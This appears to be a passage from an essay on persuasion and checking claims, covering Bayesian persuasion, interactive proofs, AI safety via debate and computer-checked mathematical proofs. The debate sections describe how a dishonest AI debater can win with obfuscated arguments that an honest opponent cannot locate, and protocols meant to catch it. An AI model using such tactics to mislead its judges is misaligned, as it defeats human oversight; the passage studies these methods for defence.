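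Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint. Any set of beliefs with the right average can come from some test, and a simple formula gives the test. The probability that it incriminates an innocent defendant is the judge's belief in innocence after an incriminating result (0.5) times the probability of that result (0.6), divided by the initial probability of innocence (0.7), which equals 3/7.

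A graph gives the same answer. The horizontal axis is the judge's belief in guilt, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's chance of a conviction, which is 0 if her belief is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. If a test can lead to either of two beliefs, his average payoff is the height, at the initial belief, of the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has height 0.6 at the initial belief of 0.3. In general, his best payoff is the height at the initial belief of the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never falls below the graph and never bends upwards. Here the envelope rises in a straight line to 1 at a belief of 0.5 and then stays flat, so he can gain from a test whenever the initial belief is between 0 and 0.5.

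*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) traces this technique to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. In the 1960s, they worked for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studying whether American negotiating tactics might reveal to the Russians what was in the US arsenal.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication between the same two parties. A prosecutor therefore can't get a rational judge who initially puts the chance of guilt at 30% to convict more than 60% of defendants, however eloquent or cunning he is. This limit on a superior reasoner holds only when the listener makes no mistakes with the evidence.

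### What the judge loses

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right about 70 defendants in 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right about 70. On average, a rational listener who understands a test can't be worse off for seeing the result, because she could always ignore it. But the judge is no better off either, because the investigation replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, and she considers the two errors equally bad.

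The judge would do better if she could bind herself in advance to a stricter standard. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get at most a third of defendants convicted (0.3/0.9). His best investigation would then incriminate only 1 in 21 innocent people, and she would be right about 97% of all defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who could commit to the sender's least favourite action unless the evidence was conclusive would force the sender to reveal everything. The commitment has to be binding because, when the judge faces a defendant who is 60% likely to be guilty, she would rather convict, and a prosecutor who expects her to do so will not use a better test.

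The guarantee that the judge is never worse off on average also requires her to know how the test works. Suppose a novice judge believes that the investigation incriminates 1 in 7 innocent people. She expects 30 of every 40 incriminated defendants to be guilty and convicts them all. If it really incriminates 6 in 7, she convicts 90 of every 100 defendants and reaches the right verdict for only 40 of the 100, far fewer than if she had ignored the evidence. Someone listening to an expert describe an unfamiliar forensic method could easily make this mistake. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, limited rationality may be the reason.

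"Bayesian Persuasion" applies its model to a lobbyist who funds studies to influence a politician. In the simple version, the lobbyist does best to fund either a study that reveals everything or no study at all. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent studies do. The paper suggests that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that sponsors may distort results afterwards, or that the real payoffs differ from those in the model. The pattern alone can't show which explanation is right.

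### The power to commit

The prosecutor must commit to his investigation, meaning that the judge knows which one he chose and he can't falsify its result. Registered drug trials come close to this, because their design is public before the results are. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same even if nobody forces him to disclose the result, as long as he can prove what he found and the judge knows what test he ran, because she can then treat silence as a sign that the result hurt his case. This scepticism therefore defeats an advocate who hides studies but doesn't protect the judge from one who chooses which studies to run.

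If the prosecutor could neither commit nor prove anything, he would call every defendant guilty and the judge would learn nothing. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) finds that commitment helps a sender in this position exactly when his best test involves chance. The prosecutor's best test does involve chance, because it must incriminate some innocent people and clear others who are no different. A test that treated all innocent people alike would either clear them all, which would lead to 30 convictions, or incriminate them all, which would lead to none. A listener could therefore usefully ask why the advocate chose a noisy test when a sharper one was available.

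A noisy test can also make an advocate look candid. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), which puts the prosecutor's game into ordinary language, describes a prosecutor who openly presents the evidence in favour of clearly innocent defendants. The judge comes to trust him and convicts in ambiguous cases too. Kamenica and Gentzkow's car salesman similarly tells some customers that a car isn't for them. This advice is honest and useful to those customers, but it also makes the others just willing enough to buy.

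### Competing tests

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) model several senders who choose tests at the same time in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. Each sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away, so an outcome is stable only if no sender would gain by revealing more.

Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also order tests. Of the 60 defendants incriminated by the prosecutor's test, 30 are innocent, so he orders a further test that identifies them, and the judge acquits them. The defence gains from further testing whenever the judge is at least 50% sure of guilt but not certain, and the prosecution gains from it whenever she is less than 50% sure but hasn't ruled guilt out. Testing therefore stops only when she knows the truth, and she convicts exactly the 30 guilty defendants.

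As with withheld studies, opposed interests protect the judge, so a second prosecutor would not help her in the same way. Neither prosecutor would want to add anything to the test that yields 60 convictions, so that outcome is stable. Full revelation is also technically stable, because neither can undo what the other's test reveals, but Gentzkow and Kamenica concede that this is an unappealing prediction when every sender would prefer to reveal nothing.

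The result is different when rivals each provide information about their own proposals. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that these senders reveal more as their number grows, but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders. Kamenica explains that competing senders never reveal strictly less than they would if they colluded, provided each can run any test, but they may reveal different information. A listener who needed the facts that colluding senders would reveal could therefore be better off if they colluded.

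Gentzkow and Kamenica's results also require tests to be free and every sender to have access to all of them. A poor defendant may be unable to afford the test that would clear him. The receiver must also be able to process everything without effort, so that no sender can use useless messages to distract the receiver from the others' evidence. This last assumption fails badly for a novice. The defence lawyer's extra test protects the judge only if she can tell that it is better than the prosecutor's.

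### The same data with a different story

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study an advocate who controls neither the data nor the test, but proposes a model, an account of how the data arose and what they imply. Everyone sees the same data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people find a model more convincing the better it fits, that is, the more probable it makes the data given their prior beliefs.

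An invented example shows how this can mislead. A fund manager trails the market for four years and then beats it for two. An investor starts with even odds that the manager is skilled. In fact, skilled managers beat the market in 75% of years and unskilled ones in 25%, and each year is independent. Each win has a likelihood ratio of 3 and each loss a ratio of 1/3, so the whole record has a ratio of 1/9, and the probability of skill falls to 10%.

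A salesman says that the manager changed strategy after the fourth year. He says the old strategy had only a 25% chance of beating the market in any year, whoever used it, so the losses are not evidence about the manager's skill. The two wins have a likelihood ratio of 9, so on his account the manager is 90% likely to be skilled.

The salesman's false story also fits the record better than the true model does, so an investor who chooses by fit will believe it. Under the true model, a skilled manager would produce this record with probability 0.75² × 0.25⁴, or 0.002, and an unskilled one with probability 0.25² × 0.75⁴, or 0.020. The average is 0.011. Under the salesman's model, the four losses have probability 0.75⁴, or 0.316. The two wins have probability 0.5625 with skill and 0.0625 without it, which average 0.3125. The whole record therefore has probability 0.316 × 0.3125, or 0.099, which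 is nine times its probability under the true model.

This is overfitting, or fitting an explanation to accidents in the data. The salesman put the change of strategy after the fourth year because the losses stopped then. To correct for this, the investor must also consider how likely she would have thought the story before seeing the record. If she would have given it a 1% chance, the odds that it is right are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and her overall probability of skill is only 17%. But a novice may not know how often funds change strategy, and a good story can make the change seem inevitable afterwards.

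Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the better such a story fits, the less it can move beliefs. In the example, the probability of skill after seeing the record is 0.5 times the probability that a skilled manager would produce it, divided by the fit. Since no probability exceeds 1, this can't exceed 0.5 divided by the fit. A story with a fit of 0.8 can't raise the investor's probability of skill above 62.5%. A story with a fit of 1 makes the record certain for both skilled and unskilled managers, so it leaves her at 50%.

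This limit protects people least when the true model fits poorly, because the salesman's story then needs only a modest fit to beat it. True models often fit poorly because they attribute much of what happens to chance. The true model of a fair coin, for example, gives any particular sequence of six tosses a probability of only 1/64. In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion into the benefit of moving someone from their initial model to the true one and the effect of then moving them to the persuader's. The second step can't improve decisions on average, but someone whose initial model was bad enough may still gain overall.

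### Competing stories

Suppose a critic wants the investor to withdraw her money. The truth implies only a 10% chance of skill, but its fit is 0.011, compared with 0.099 for the salesman's account, so it would not persuade her. The critic can do better by claiming that every fund of this kind was bound to beat the market in the last two years. Only the four losses then count as evidence about skill, which reduces the probability of skill to 1.2%, and the fit is 0.16. The salesman can answer that the old strategy was bound to lose every year, which raises his fit to 0.31 and keeps the probability of skill at 90%.

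Each side can keep beating the other by leaving less to chance, until one of them explains all six years as inevitable, whether or not the manager is skilled. That story has a fit of 1, so neither side can beat it, and the investor returns to her 50% belief. She has heard both sides and learned nothing from a record that should have taken her to 10%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam reach the more general conclusion that competition between persuaders "tends to neutralize the data". In the 2019 version of the paper, they write that a wrong model often beats the true one because it fits better.

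The defence lawyer helped the judge because the judge already knew what each test result meant. The investor relies on the advocates to tell her what the record means, so a second advocate may only give her another false interpretation. This conclusion depends on people choosing explanations by how well they fit the record, which experiments on how laypeople judge explanations can test.

### Tests in the laboratory

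*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested the role of commitment in a framework that covers both disclosure and Bayesian persuasion. The theory predicts that more commitment should reduce the information a sender conveys when receivers can verify messages, and increase it when they can't. For example, if the prosecutor can prove his findings but can't commit, the judge's scepticism makes him reveal everything, whereas commitment lets him choose a vaguer test. If he can't prove his findings, the judge learns nothing unless the prosecutor can commit.

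People in the experiment responded to commitment in the predicted directions, but not all by the predicted amounts. Some senders acted as if they had overlooked their power to commit, which *Rules and Commitment in Communication* calls commitment blindness. They revealed too much when receivers could verify messages and too little when receivers couldn't. Real advocates may therefore steer listeners less skilfully than the theory allows, although an experienced prosecutor might not make this mistake.

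Another experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), added a second sender. Two senders revealed more than one had, and receivers used the information and earned more. This supports the case for competition, but the senders did not reach the full disclosure that the theory predicted.

More recent studies use language models as players. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) had models try to persuade other models and found that larger models, as senders, disclosed information in ways closer to what Bayesian persuasion predicts. One sign of this was that their successive messages were less alike. This is weak evidence of strategy, because a model can vary its wording without choosing its evidence any better. The receiving models were also not perfect Bayesians, as the study notes.

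*Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on 62 games with known theoretical solutions, and only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, matched the theory well enough to be used in further experiments. Those experiments supported the idea that a sender's advantage comes partly from proposing first, not only from knowing more. This fits the case of the judge who binds herself to a strict standard before the prosecutor chooses his test. But the researchers had picked these two models for matching the theory, so the models' behaviour is a poor guide to what people would do. One prompt in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tells the model playing the listener that it updates by Bayes' rule and always picks the best action. A model that follows this prompt acts like the judge in the theory, who knows exactly how often the test incriminates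 the innocent, something a novice usually doesn't know.

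## Proof systems in which a weak checker tests a stronger prover

A novice often can't apply Bayes' rule to an argument, because they can't estimate how good a case a clever speaker could make for a false claim. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems take, offers procedures for which anyone can calculate how likely a false claim is to pass, however clever the speaker is. Computer scientists call the speaker the prover and the listener the checker. They assume that the prover has unlimited computing power and may lie, while the checker is honest but can do only quick computations, meaning those that run in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

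### Short certificates

A certificate is a short piece of evidence that a checker can test quickly. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8051 is not prime. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a certificate and no false "yes" does. Suppose a prover claims that three colours are enough to colour 100 towns on a map so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to colour the towns, far too many to try. But if the prover supplies a colouring, the checker only has to look at both ends of each road, and roads can join at most 4,950 pairs of towns.

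Most computer scientists believe that finding certificates is sometimes much harder than checking them, though nobody has proved it. A true "no" may also be harder to prove than a true "yes". If no colouring works, the prover has no colouring to show, and nobody knows of another kind of short certificate that would work in every case.

### Showing that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same, or isomorphic, if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other, and that renumbering is a certificate that they are the same. Nobody knows of a short certificate that exists for every pair of graphs that differ. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) describes how a prover can still convince a checker that two graphs differ, by answering the checker's questions.

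Take a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles. Both graphs have six points and six lines, and every point has two lines. Anyone can see that these two differ, but with thousands of points a checker might not be able to tell. She can then do the following:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renumbers its points at random and sends the prover the new list of lines.
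3. She asks which graph she started from.
4. She repeats this 20 times with fresh coin tosses, and rejects the claim if the prover ever answers wrongly.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the renumbered copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and his chance of 20 correct guesses is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The likelihood ratio of 20 correct answers is therefore 1,048,576. A checker who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the claim that the graphs differ should end with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

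She still doesn't know why the graphs differ. The prover tells her only which graph she picked, which she already knew, and never mentions that one of them is in two pieces. The transcript also wouldn't be enough to convince a friend, who would have to trust that she kept the coin tosses secret.

The 2023 survey *On the works of Avi Wigderson* describes zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything about why. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that every NP question has one if secure encryption exists. In the map example, the prover randomly swaps the three colours, locks each town's colour in its own box, and lets the checker open the two boxes at the ends of one road she picks. He makes a fresh swap before each round, so she sees only two random, different colours. If he had no valid colouring, each round would have at least one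 road where she would catch him. Even with 4,950 roads, about 68,000 rounds would cut his chance of going undetected to one in a million.

### Longer conversations and spot checks

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff, Noam Nisan and Adi Shamir showed that a single untrusted prover can convince a checker, through conversation, of the right answer to any question that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. This result, written IP = PSPACE, covers questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

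The method turns the prover's claim into a claim about polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + x + 5. Two different polynomials with no power above x¹⁰ can agree for at most ten values of x. If the prover lies by giving the wrong polynomial, and the checker picks x at random from a billion values, his polynomial has at most a 10 in a billion chance of giving the right value. If it gives a wrong value, he has to defend that value in a claim about a simpler expression, and the process repeats until the checker can do the calculation herself.

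A probabilistically checkable proof lets the checker read only a few randomly chosen places. Any NP certificate can be rewritten in a longer form so that, if the claim is false, reading a fixed number of bits will probably reveal an error, however long the proof is. A random spot check of the proof about horses had a 1 in 99 chance of hitting the bad step, but the rewriting makes any false proof go wrong in many places. The rewriting must start from a fully formal proof, so it can't help with an argument in ordinary English about a drug.

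### Two provers who contradict each other

A checker may also be able to use one prover against another. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, rewarding each for winning. They prove that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE. If the two debaters, Alice and Bob, make one statement each, Alice wins if she can make a statement that leads the judge to accept her answer whatever Bob replies. A longer debate adds more alternations of "there is a statement" and "whatever the reply". The result follows because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE question can be put in this form.

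Their example of counting primes shows how a dispute shrinks. Suppose Alice claims that there are 1,029 primes below 8,192, when there are 1,028. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and her figures must add up. If she correctly gives 564 for the lower half, she has to give 465 for the upper half, which has only 464. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide it in turn. After 13 halvings she is defending the claim that a single number, say 8051, is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of figures and test that one number. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false half to choose, and she would have won.

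Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all primes of up to 100 digits would take about 330 rounds. Under the same rules, if Alice makes 40 false claims in ten minutes and her conclusion needs all of them to be true, Bob can win by defeating just one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge must read of a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. For a computation of about a million simple steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to find the step and three to check it.

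Goldman's novice uses a debate to work out who knows more, and then has to infer who is right. In the debates Irving and colleagues propose, the judge can skip that inference, because a false claim must have a false part and a perfect opponent will find it. But they call their complexity results "analogies only", and say it is an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in real debates.

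### Flaws that neither side can find

The theorem requires Bob to know which half of Alice's claim is false. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, had people debate physics problems and found that the debater in Bob's position often doesn't know this. A dishonest debater could frequently construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

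The method is easiest to see in logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false conclusion F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and offers two premises, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second premise is false. If A is false, the first premise is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one premise is false, and Bob can't tell which. Alice then defends each premise in a similar way, using a new unsettled statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 premises, only one of them false, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

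Barnes and Christiano also give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A test for primes shows that it has factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater can say that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would fool judges in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so his failure to find the error means little.

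In the physics debates, the researchers saw no comparable way to expose an obfuscated argument. Honest arguments there were also long and depended on nearly every step, and two had reached about 30 statements with less than half of the argument written out. A dishonest opponent could reply to an honest argument by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated one. This evidence comes from a few worked examples, though, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

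If obfuscation can't be detected, debaters with limited computing power can settle far fewer problems than PSPACE contains. The judge can then trust essentially only conclusions whose full arguments the debaters could have written out and checked. Barnes and Christiano think this excludes much of what experts know, because an expert's justified confidence often rests on experience that can't be broken into steps a layperson could verify.

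### Making the prover find the error

One early response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), gives rules under which the honest side can win with limited computing power. But the debaters must be able to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in that form can be far too long for even an AI system to produce.

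*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead allows Bob to be unsure. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability of each. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until the judge can settle the last subclaim directly. Alice earns points in proportion to the errors she finds in Bob's estimates.

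Suppose Alice's false claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the claim is certainly false but that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's figure is only ten percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one percentage point. She therefore gains very little, and Bob wins without finding the false subclaim.

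By the theorem, an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. An honest Bob can win, on average over many questions, against a dishonest Alice even if her argument is not stable. An argument is stable if small chances of error in the subclaims add up to only a small chance of error in the conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

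For example, suppose the conclusion is that most of 99 studies favour a drug. If 66 of them do, at least 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 do, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and ρ is 50. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100. Under these rules, Alice may lose even when she defends a correct proof of this kind, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give mathematical subclaims to a proof assistant such as Lean and debate only the rest.

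Another limitation is how much computation Bob may need. By the theorem, he need not use much more than Alice, but the bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each stage. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by their definition of stability. Three researchers who had since joined as co-authors found and fixed it.

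*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kind of problem. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob either wins by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, or picks a subclaim at random for her to divide further, so he need not know where any of the lies are. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a majority of 99 studies are favourable, and lists 66 of them. At most 49 can be favourable, so at least 17 of the 66 are lies, and Bob picks a lie at least a quarter of the time. With three such stages, he reaches a lie that the judge can recognise in at least 1 debate in 64. Holding 300 debates would catch Alice about 99% of the time, whereas checking everything would involve about 970,000 claims. This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average.

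Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if they use only the judge's answers to questions. Three stages of 100 steps each, all of which must be correct, would take on the order of a million questions. The proof that IP = PSPACE avoids this limit by using the inner workings of the checker's computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this method would work with people, since it would more or less require reading the code of human judgement.

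### What the judge still has to get right

In these theorems, the judge's answer to each of the smallest questions counts as the truth. Suppose the judge in the debate about primes below 8,192 mistakenly believes that 1 is prime. If Alice gives the correct total of 1,028, Bob can steer the dispute to the number 1 and win. The winning answer is then 1,029, and better debaters will reach it more reliably. Asking the judge again can correct occasional slips, but not a mistake the judge always makes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they hope future protocols will address.

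The judge also can't check some premises. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate about laetrile might narrow to what happened to one patient in one trial, but the judge would still have to trust the record. Ambiguity is another problem, because a debater can say something vague and choose its meaning later. Barnes and Christiano's remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the speaker when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy. The copy has no record of which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

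Reliable answers to the smallest questions can settle a debate only if there is an agreed rule for combining them. Li and colleagues assume that everyone accepts such a rule before the debate starts, for instance that a claim is true if most published studies support it. If a company has published three favourable trials and hidden seven others, every subclaim about the published trials may be correct and the conclusion still wrong. An opponent could attack the rule, but then the judge would have to decide what makes a good rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that work in this field generally assumes that the right answer belongs to a class of questions that a fixed number of claims and replies could settle. It is hard to say whether a philosophical question belongs to such a class. Two debaters might narrow a dispute about God to whether the physical constants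 would be surprising without a designer, and the judge would have no agreed procedure for deciding that.

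## How mathematicians handled proofs that almost no one could check

In the theorems about debate, everyone accepts the rules in advance, and the judge can settle the last small question alone. Mathematicians have had neither advantage when a colleague presented a proof too long or too unfamiliar to check. But in three famous cases they came to agree that the proof was right. In a fourth, a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, they still don't agree after 14 years.

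### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie guessed that four colours are enough for any map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. It was short enough for any mathematician to read, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Much of Kempe's method survived. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and consider one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, merging that country into one of them gives a smaller map, so four colours are enough for the new map. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so four colours are enough for the original map too. A smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement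 reducible if it can't appear in such a map. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so Kempe had only a few cases to deal with, but his argument failed for countries with five neighbours.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the case that Kempe had failed to prove with a list of nearly 2,000 larger arrangements. They argued, in hundreds of pages of hand-checked diagrams, that a smallest five-colour map must contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to confirm that every arrangement on the list is reducible. Nobody could repeat the computer's part by hand, and few people wanted to read the rest. According to an often repeated story, when Haken's son lectured on the proof, listeners over forty distrusted the computer and those under forty distrusted the hand calculations.

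The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, a proof had been something a mathematician could survey, meaning go through and check. Mathematicians believed the crucial part of Appel and Haken's proof because a computer had run a program with a successful result. Tymoczko regarded this result as experimental, which made the evidence for the theorem partly empirical.

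Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician far better than his colleagues. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, but later he begins to write that a proof is too long to include and that he has verified it himself. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they trust Simon so much that they accept all his results under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, even if there are better grounds for trusting the computer.

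Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations and assumed that whoever did them was reliable. If that makes a proof empirical, the proof of the four-colour theorem was not the first empirical one. Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof helps people find out that it is a proof but isn't part of what makes it one. Both replies seem right, but the comparison with Simon is still useful. The Martians have only Simon's record to go on, whereas anyone who doubts a computer can read its program, write another and run it on a different machine. How much better this is than trusting Simon depends on whether anyone carries out these checks.

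In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the original proof of the four color theorem, gave up, and produced their own by the same general method. Their proof required checking only 633 arrangements of map regions, and they published programs that others could run. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished a version in the proof assistant Coq that covered both the hand arguments and the computer calculations.

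### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant has a formal language for writing mathematical statements, a short list of axioms taken as given, and some simple rules of inference. One rule, for example, allows inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". A proof in this language is a very long chain of steps, each applying one rule to axioms or earlier results. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that each step fits a rule.

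Suppose someone enters the false proof that 2 = 1. Cancelling a − b from both sides uses the library theorem that if xz = yz and z is not 0, then x = y. To apply it, the user must prove that a − b is not 0. This is impossible because a equals b, so the kernel rejects the step. Human readers miss the mistake because the condition isn't written on the page.

The user types a short instruction instead of writing out every step, and other parts of the software search for the steps. The kernel checks whatever these parts produce, so they can be complicated and full of mistakes without endangering the result, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof.

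People still have to trust the kernel. De Moura (2025) notes in *Verified Collaboration* that users of Lean, the proof assistant he created, can export a proof and run it through checkers that other people have written in other programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, but says a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is reasonable, though two programmers could misread the same rule. Somebody also has to check that the formal definition of a map matches what Guthrie had in mind.

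Floris van Doorn, a mathematician quoted in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, says that entering the proofs from one textbook page by hand can take days or weeks, even when the library already contains every concept on that page.

Tymoczko's argument still applies to Gonthier's proof, since a person who relies on it believes the theorem because a machine ran correctly. But that person now has to trust the definitions, which a mathematician can read, and a small program that many people have used on many other proofs, instead of hundreds of pages of diagrams and a program written for one theorem.

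### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. According to the classification theorem, each belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Around 100 mathematicians proved this in several hundred articles, most written between the 1950s and the early 1980s. Specialists could follow every step, but hardly anyone could have read the whole proof, so each author relied on the others' results.

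Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but it still had a gap. The part about quasithin groups depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Some specialists knew this, and the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre complained about it, but other mathematicians went on using the theorem. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages.

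For some twenty years, mathematicians treated a theorem as proved even though its proof had a gap that large. They turned out to be right, so their confidence must have rested partly on something other than the written proof. It came in part from specialists' sense that the methods would work for the missing part, as they had for similar parts, and in part from people applying the theorem without running into contradictions. The absence of contradictions is some evidence, but it is strong only if a missing 27th exception would have caused trouble that somebody noticed.

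Like Easwaran, Aschbacher expects mathematicians to be able to repair any errors in the proof, because, as he argued in 2005, the chance that any single error can't easily be repaired is close to zero. That alone doesn't make the theorem very probably true, because the proof may contain many errors. If there are 1,000 errors and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one is fatal is almost 10%. If each has a one in a million chance, it is 0.1%. Only someone who knows the proof well can judge which figure is more accurate.

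The number of such people is falling. Gorenstein died in 1992, and by 2015 the leading experts were mostly in their sixties and seventies. Gorenstein had begun a second-generation proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to put the whole argument in one place, in a form newcomers could learn from. Its first volume appeared in 1994 and its tenth in 2023, with more planned. In 2012 Gonthier and colleagues finished a formal version of one early part, the theorem that Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 about groups with an odd number of elements. Feit and Thompson's proof took about 250 pages, a small fraction of the whole argument.

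### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof he had developed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. Like Appel and Haken, he reduced an infinite problem to a long list of cases and used computers to rule them out. The written part was about 300 pages long, and the programs and data took up around three gigabytes.

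The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the field, gave Hales's proof to 12 referees. After about four years, the panel's head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. They had found no serious error but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the mathematical part in 2005.

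The referees had no record of judging similar proofs from which they could have calculated the 99%. They also worked as a panel on the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 12 independent readers. But their report was unusually candid in telling readers how much of the checking they had been unable to do. Most referees say only whether a paper should be published.

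Hales was not satisfied either, so in 2003 he started a project called Flyspeck to formalise the whole proof, which he estimated would take 20 years of labour. He and more than 20 collaborators finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Along the way they reorganised the proof and corrected mistakes in the original text, but kept its main idea. Anyone who doubts the proof can now rerun the check without needing another panel of referees.

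### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

In 1985, David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the abc conjecture, which is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The conjecture is that c can't be much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and their product is 330, much more than 15. For 1 + 8 = 9, the product is only 2 × 3 = 6, which is less than 9. The exact claim is that, for any exponent above 1, c is at most a fixed constant times the product raised to that exponent.

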